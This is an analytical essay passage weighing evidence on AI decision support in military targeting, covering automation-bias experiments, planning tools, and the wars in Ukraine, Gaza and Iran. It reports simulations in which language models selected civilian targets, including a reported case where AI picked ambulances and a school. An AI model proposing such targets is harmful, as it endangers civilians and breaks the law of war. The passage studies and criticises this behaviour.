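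The comparison is useful but generous, since an office is far more predictable than a battlefield and has no enemy trying to feed the thermostat false readings. Wood also assumes that states and companies act in good faith and at least try to obey the law. Critics' concern about pressure to attack more targets is partly about what happens when that assumption is wrong.

Wood's defence gives Meerveld and colleagues only limited support. He agrees with the critics that an operator who has to press a button may still lack the understanding needed for meaningful control. He then distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" ones, which relieve the person of deciding. A weapon with tight limits could belong to the first group, while a program whose proposals an officer accepts without much thought would seem to belong to the second. On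 this view, an autonomous weapon may sometimes leave people with more control than decision support does, although the 2023 paper treats such weapons as generally immoral and decision support as close to a duty.

### Opaque software and a more cautious tone

Many learning systems are also opaque, meaning even experts struggle to explain how they get from data to output. An officer who cannot follow a recommendation has little basis for overruling it. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) largely agreed with the critics about how serious this problem is in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, an August article for the online magazine War on the Rocks.

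They give an example from their own research on mission planning. In Bayesian optimization, a program proposes an option, gets feedback on how well it works or how the user reacts, and uses that feedback to choose its next proposal. It often relies on a statistical model called a Gaussian process to estimate the value of options it has not yet tried. The model typically assumes smoothness, meaning a small change in the input produces a small change in the result. This assumption often fails in war. If a helicopter's route moves a short distance past the end of a ridge, for instance, the aircraft may suddenly become visible to enemy radar. A planner who does not know about the assumption has no reason to distrust the program at that point.

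Lindelauf and Meerveld blame commercial incentives for part of the problem. Companies may not bother to make such methods explainable, or they may do so but keep the methods secret from competitors. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that let trusted government partners inspect a system while keeping it closed to the general market. They also want armed forces to develop enough in-house expertise to judge what they are buying.

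Inspection would help against secrecy, but it would help less with systems that even their makers cannot fully explain. Lindelauf and Meerveld acknowledge that modern AI is becoming harder to understand and verify. They write that even for a fairly narrow task, such as recognising objects in images, explanations often get worse when conditions differ from those in the training data. An enemy has good reason to create such conditions.

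Lindelauf and Meerveld write more cautiously now than in 2023. The earlier paper warned against ignoring AI and cited its benefits with few reservations about whether products worked as promised. They now see a gap between what companies such as Palantir and Helsing advertise and what is realistic in complex operations. They tell armed forces not to let fear of falling behind other states speed up deployment, and they predict that irresponsible deployment will prove operationally unsound as well as unethical. In their policy note from that spring, they write that drone swarms place "unduly high cognitive demands" on their operators, whereas the 2023 paper presented AI as relief for overloaded people.

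The two authors still want armed forces to develop AI and to work closely with industry. Their warning against hasty purchases is not a retraction, since it is compatible with a duty to investigate what AI can do. The August article addresses how quickly armed forces adopt AI, but not Bo and Dorsey's complaint about how quickly people make decisions once they have it.

The Dutch setting has also changed. In November 2026, Lindelauf was a guest on a Dutch radio podcast about AI and national vulnerability. In *De Strateeg*, a notice about the episode for the think tank HCSS, de Cuijper (2026) reports that experts see the Dutch armed forces as a leader in adopting AI and applying it in operations. She describes Europe's dependence on American technology as a weakness and suggests that the digital infrastructure on which society and the armed forces rely may be a greater challenge than military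 technology.

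## Whether AI support improves military decisions

Meerveld and colleagues did not measure AI's effects. Researchers have since tested how soldiers treat AI advice and how well AI makes plans, and armed forces have used AI decision support in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

### How soldiers treat AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Critics of decision support mostly worry about automation bias, but aversion can also kill. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this under extreme stress, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

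In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most of the ten rounds they then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

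In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was well tested, but whether the source was a person or a program made little difference.

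Kahn and colleagues report far more algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice 44.4 percent of the time and the public 45.1 percent. These figures are probably too high. The researchers write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they counted 516 cadet rounds, and the total number of easy rounds with AI advice works out at about 519. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

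The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, though West Point's training may not explain it. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve, and so had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but they could not separate the effect of training from the kind of person who enters West Point. They also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a planner never looks for a school because the software has not marked one.

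*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

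This is good evidence against the idea that officers approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they use the advice well, because the reported results concern willingness to approve strikes, and reluctance is right only when the recommendation is unsound. Officers may also trust software less than they trust their colleagues and still trust both too much. The finding about detailed information supports Lindelauf and Meerveld's call for explainable systems, if the explanations help officers reject bad recommendations as well as accept good ones. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

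In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting a patrol. In each of 12 video clips, they decided whether to shoot a stranger who carried either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. In one series the trainees made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so correct labels could have helped, but they did not. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and 81 people may be too few to reveal a small effect.

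All three experiments suggest that over-reliance is less automatic than many critics assume. They also pose a problem for the duty claim, because a tool cannot protect anyone if officers ignore it. But none reproduced the pressure of approving targets hour after hour in a war. Caution may also fade with experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

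### Whether AI plans better

COA-GPT is an experimental program that drafts courses of action, the third step of the military decision-making process. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory gave a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) military doctrine and information about a mission, and it produced draft plans within seconds for a commander to review and correct. They tested it in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II and reported that it outperformed other AI methods. But a game is a poor substitute for a war, in which the rules can change and reports from the field may be false.

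In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, uses COA-GPT as his case study. He accepts that AI can speed up planning and reduce the load on staff, but he objects to relying too much on numbers. He draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that counts of forces miss courage and the will to fight, that nobody can predict how an enemy will react, and that much information in war is wrong. Gallitelli also warns of overfitting, where a model matches past examples so closely that it handles new situations badly.

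His main historical example is the Vietnam War, in which the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used the number of enemy dead to measure progress. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered it an effective measure. A planning program using those figures would have produced plans very quickly, but they would have been bad plans. The example raises a problem for Meerveld and colleagues, who expect computers to reduce bias partly by processing more data.

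But it was human planners who trusted the body count, so Gallitelli's history is a warning about bad measures, whoever uses them. He still supports some quantitative measures, such as force ratios and casualty estimates, and cites a study of 752 battles in their favour. He wants armed forces to use AI as a tool while commanders keep the final judgement, which is close to the 2023 paper's position.

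The US Air Force compared planning with and without AI in a test in Las Vegas called DASH 2. Early findings suggest that the AI systems were much faster than human-only teams and about as accurate, according to iHLS's *Human-AI Collaboration Tested to Improve Battlefield Decision-Making*. This supports the claim that AI saves time but not the claim that it improves decisions. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns against confusing military advantage with better decision-making, and a plan that is produced faster but is no more accurate illustrates the difference.

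Language models can also propose illegal attacks. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 making the decisions. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and all three models broke this rule, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, and Drinkall's score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

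The differences between models matter for the duty claim because an armed force that adopts AI also chooses a level of legal risk. The results are weaker evidence of how military systems perform in practice. Drinkall tested general-use models acting without an officer to stop them, and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. All three models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI reported that AI had selected civilians, ambulances and a school in Iran as military targets, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026).

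Tests of a model alone could overstate or understate the danger of using it, because an attentive officer might stop most of these attacks, while a hurried one might miss errors that would be obvious in a laboratory. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the whole system, including the data, the screen, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work.

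### What the wars show about speed

The best-documented benefit of AI in targeting is that it saves labour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, to do work that had required a team of 2,000 in 2003. This confirms that software can relieve overloaded staff, but not that it makes civilians safer, since an army could use the people it frees to find more targets.

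Ukraine uses the programs Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and produce recommendations, according to Kahn and colleagues. Ukraine is a favourable case for the duty claim because it is defending itself against an invasion, so the missing premise about a just aim is easy to supply. But we cannot infer from Ukraine's use of the software how many lives it has saved, or whether Ukrainian staff would have made worse decisions without it.

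In Gaza, AI helped to remove a practical limit on bombing, the shortage of known targets. In earlier conflicts, Israel's air force had run out of targets within weeks, and in 2019 the government announced a directorate to build up a supply in advance, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. During the war that began in 2023, the military used systems called the Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters.

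How the Israeli military used these systems is disputed. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, alleges that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before, by producing targets at unprecedented speed and making mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The Israeli military says that highly trained people, not AI, make its targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. Both accounts could be partly right, because a person can approve every target on a list that only AI could have compiled so quickly. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

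Israel also used AI for one of the tasks that Meerveld and colleagues recommend, estimating harm to civilians. Its software combined drone footage with mobile-phone signals to count the people in an area, according to the NZ Herald. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told the newspaper that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, cites soldiers' testimony that the number rose to about 15 for one low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. If the testimony is right, a better estimate would have done little to protect civilians, because commanders had raised the number of deaths they would accept.

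The United States used AI on a similar scale against Iran. AI helped its forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by Georgia Tech (2026). They used Maven with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to identify and prioritize targets. On the first morning, 28 February 2026, missiles also hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Just Security reported at least 165 deaths, while a UN mission later reported 157. A preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were likely responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence.

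The *Los Angeles Times* found out why the outdated information stayed in the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

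AI's part in the strike is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's article is from a partisan newsletter, and its headline is stronger than the reported finding. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

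Supporters of AI can also cite Minab. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to check. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This might well prevent similar mistakes. However, an ordinary link between the two databases could have brought the analyst's note to the planners' attention without AI, so Minab is weak support for the premise that no simpler remedy would work.

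Bo and Dorsey warned that speed would encourage more attacks, and Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany explain how this could happen even if every target were lawful. The law of war does not require armies to attack every lawful target, and they have often left such targets alone, sometimes because they could not attack them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might find 100 targets in a year while an AI system finds 50 in a day. An army that attacked all of them could cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

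Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument. He leaves open whether a government determined to bomb widely would have caused much less destruction without AI. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how the same governments would have fought without AI.

### A worked example

The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about a tool, as an invented example shows. Suppose planners overlook a protected site, such as a school, in 10 of every 100 strikes. With a new tool, they catch 6 of these 10 errors but overlook 3 sites that they would otherwise have noticed, which leaves 7 errors per 100 strikes. The tool also speeds up planning, so the force carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, and the total number of errors rises from 10 to 21.

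| | Strikes | Protected sites overlooked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| With the tool, same number of strikes | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| With the tool, three times as many strikes | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| Without the tool, three times as many strikes | 300 | 30 | 10% |

A supporter would compare the 21 errors with the 30 expected if the force had carried out the same 300 strikes without the tool, only more slowly. On that assumption, the tool spared 9 protected sites. A critic would compare the 21 errors with the 10 expected from 100 strikes, assuming the other 200 happened only because planning became easier. In that case, the tool led to 11 more errors. The supporter could reply that the extra strikes shortened the war or stopped enemy attacks on civilians, but that would need separate evidence.

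Better training would narrow the disagreement but not end it. If planners learned to avoid all 3 new errors, the error rate would fall to 4 percent, but 300 strikes would still produce 12 errors, compared with 10 before the tool arrived. To keep the total from rising, commanders would also have to limit strikes to 250.
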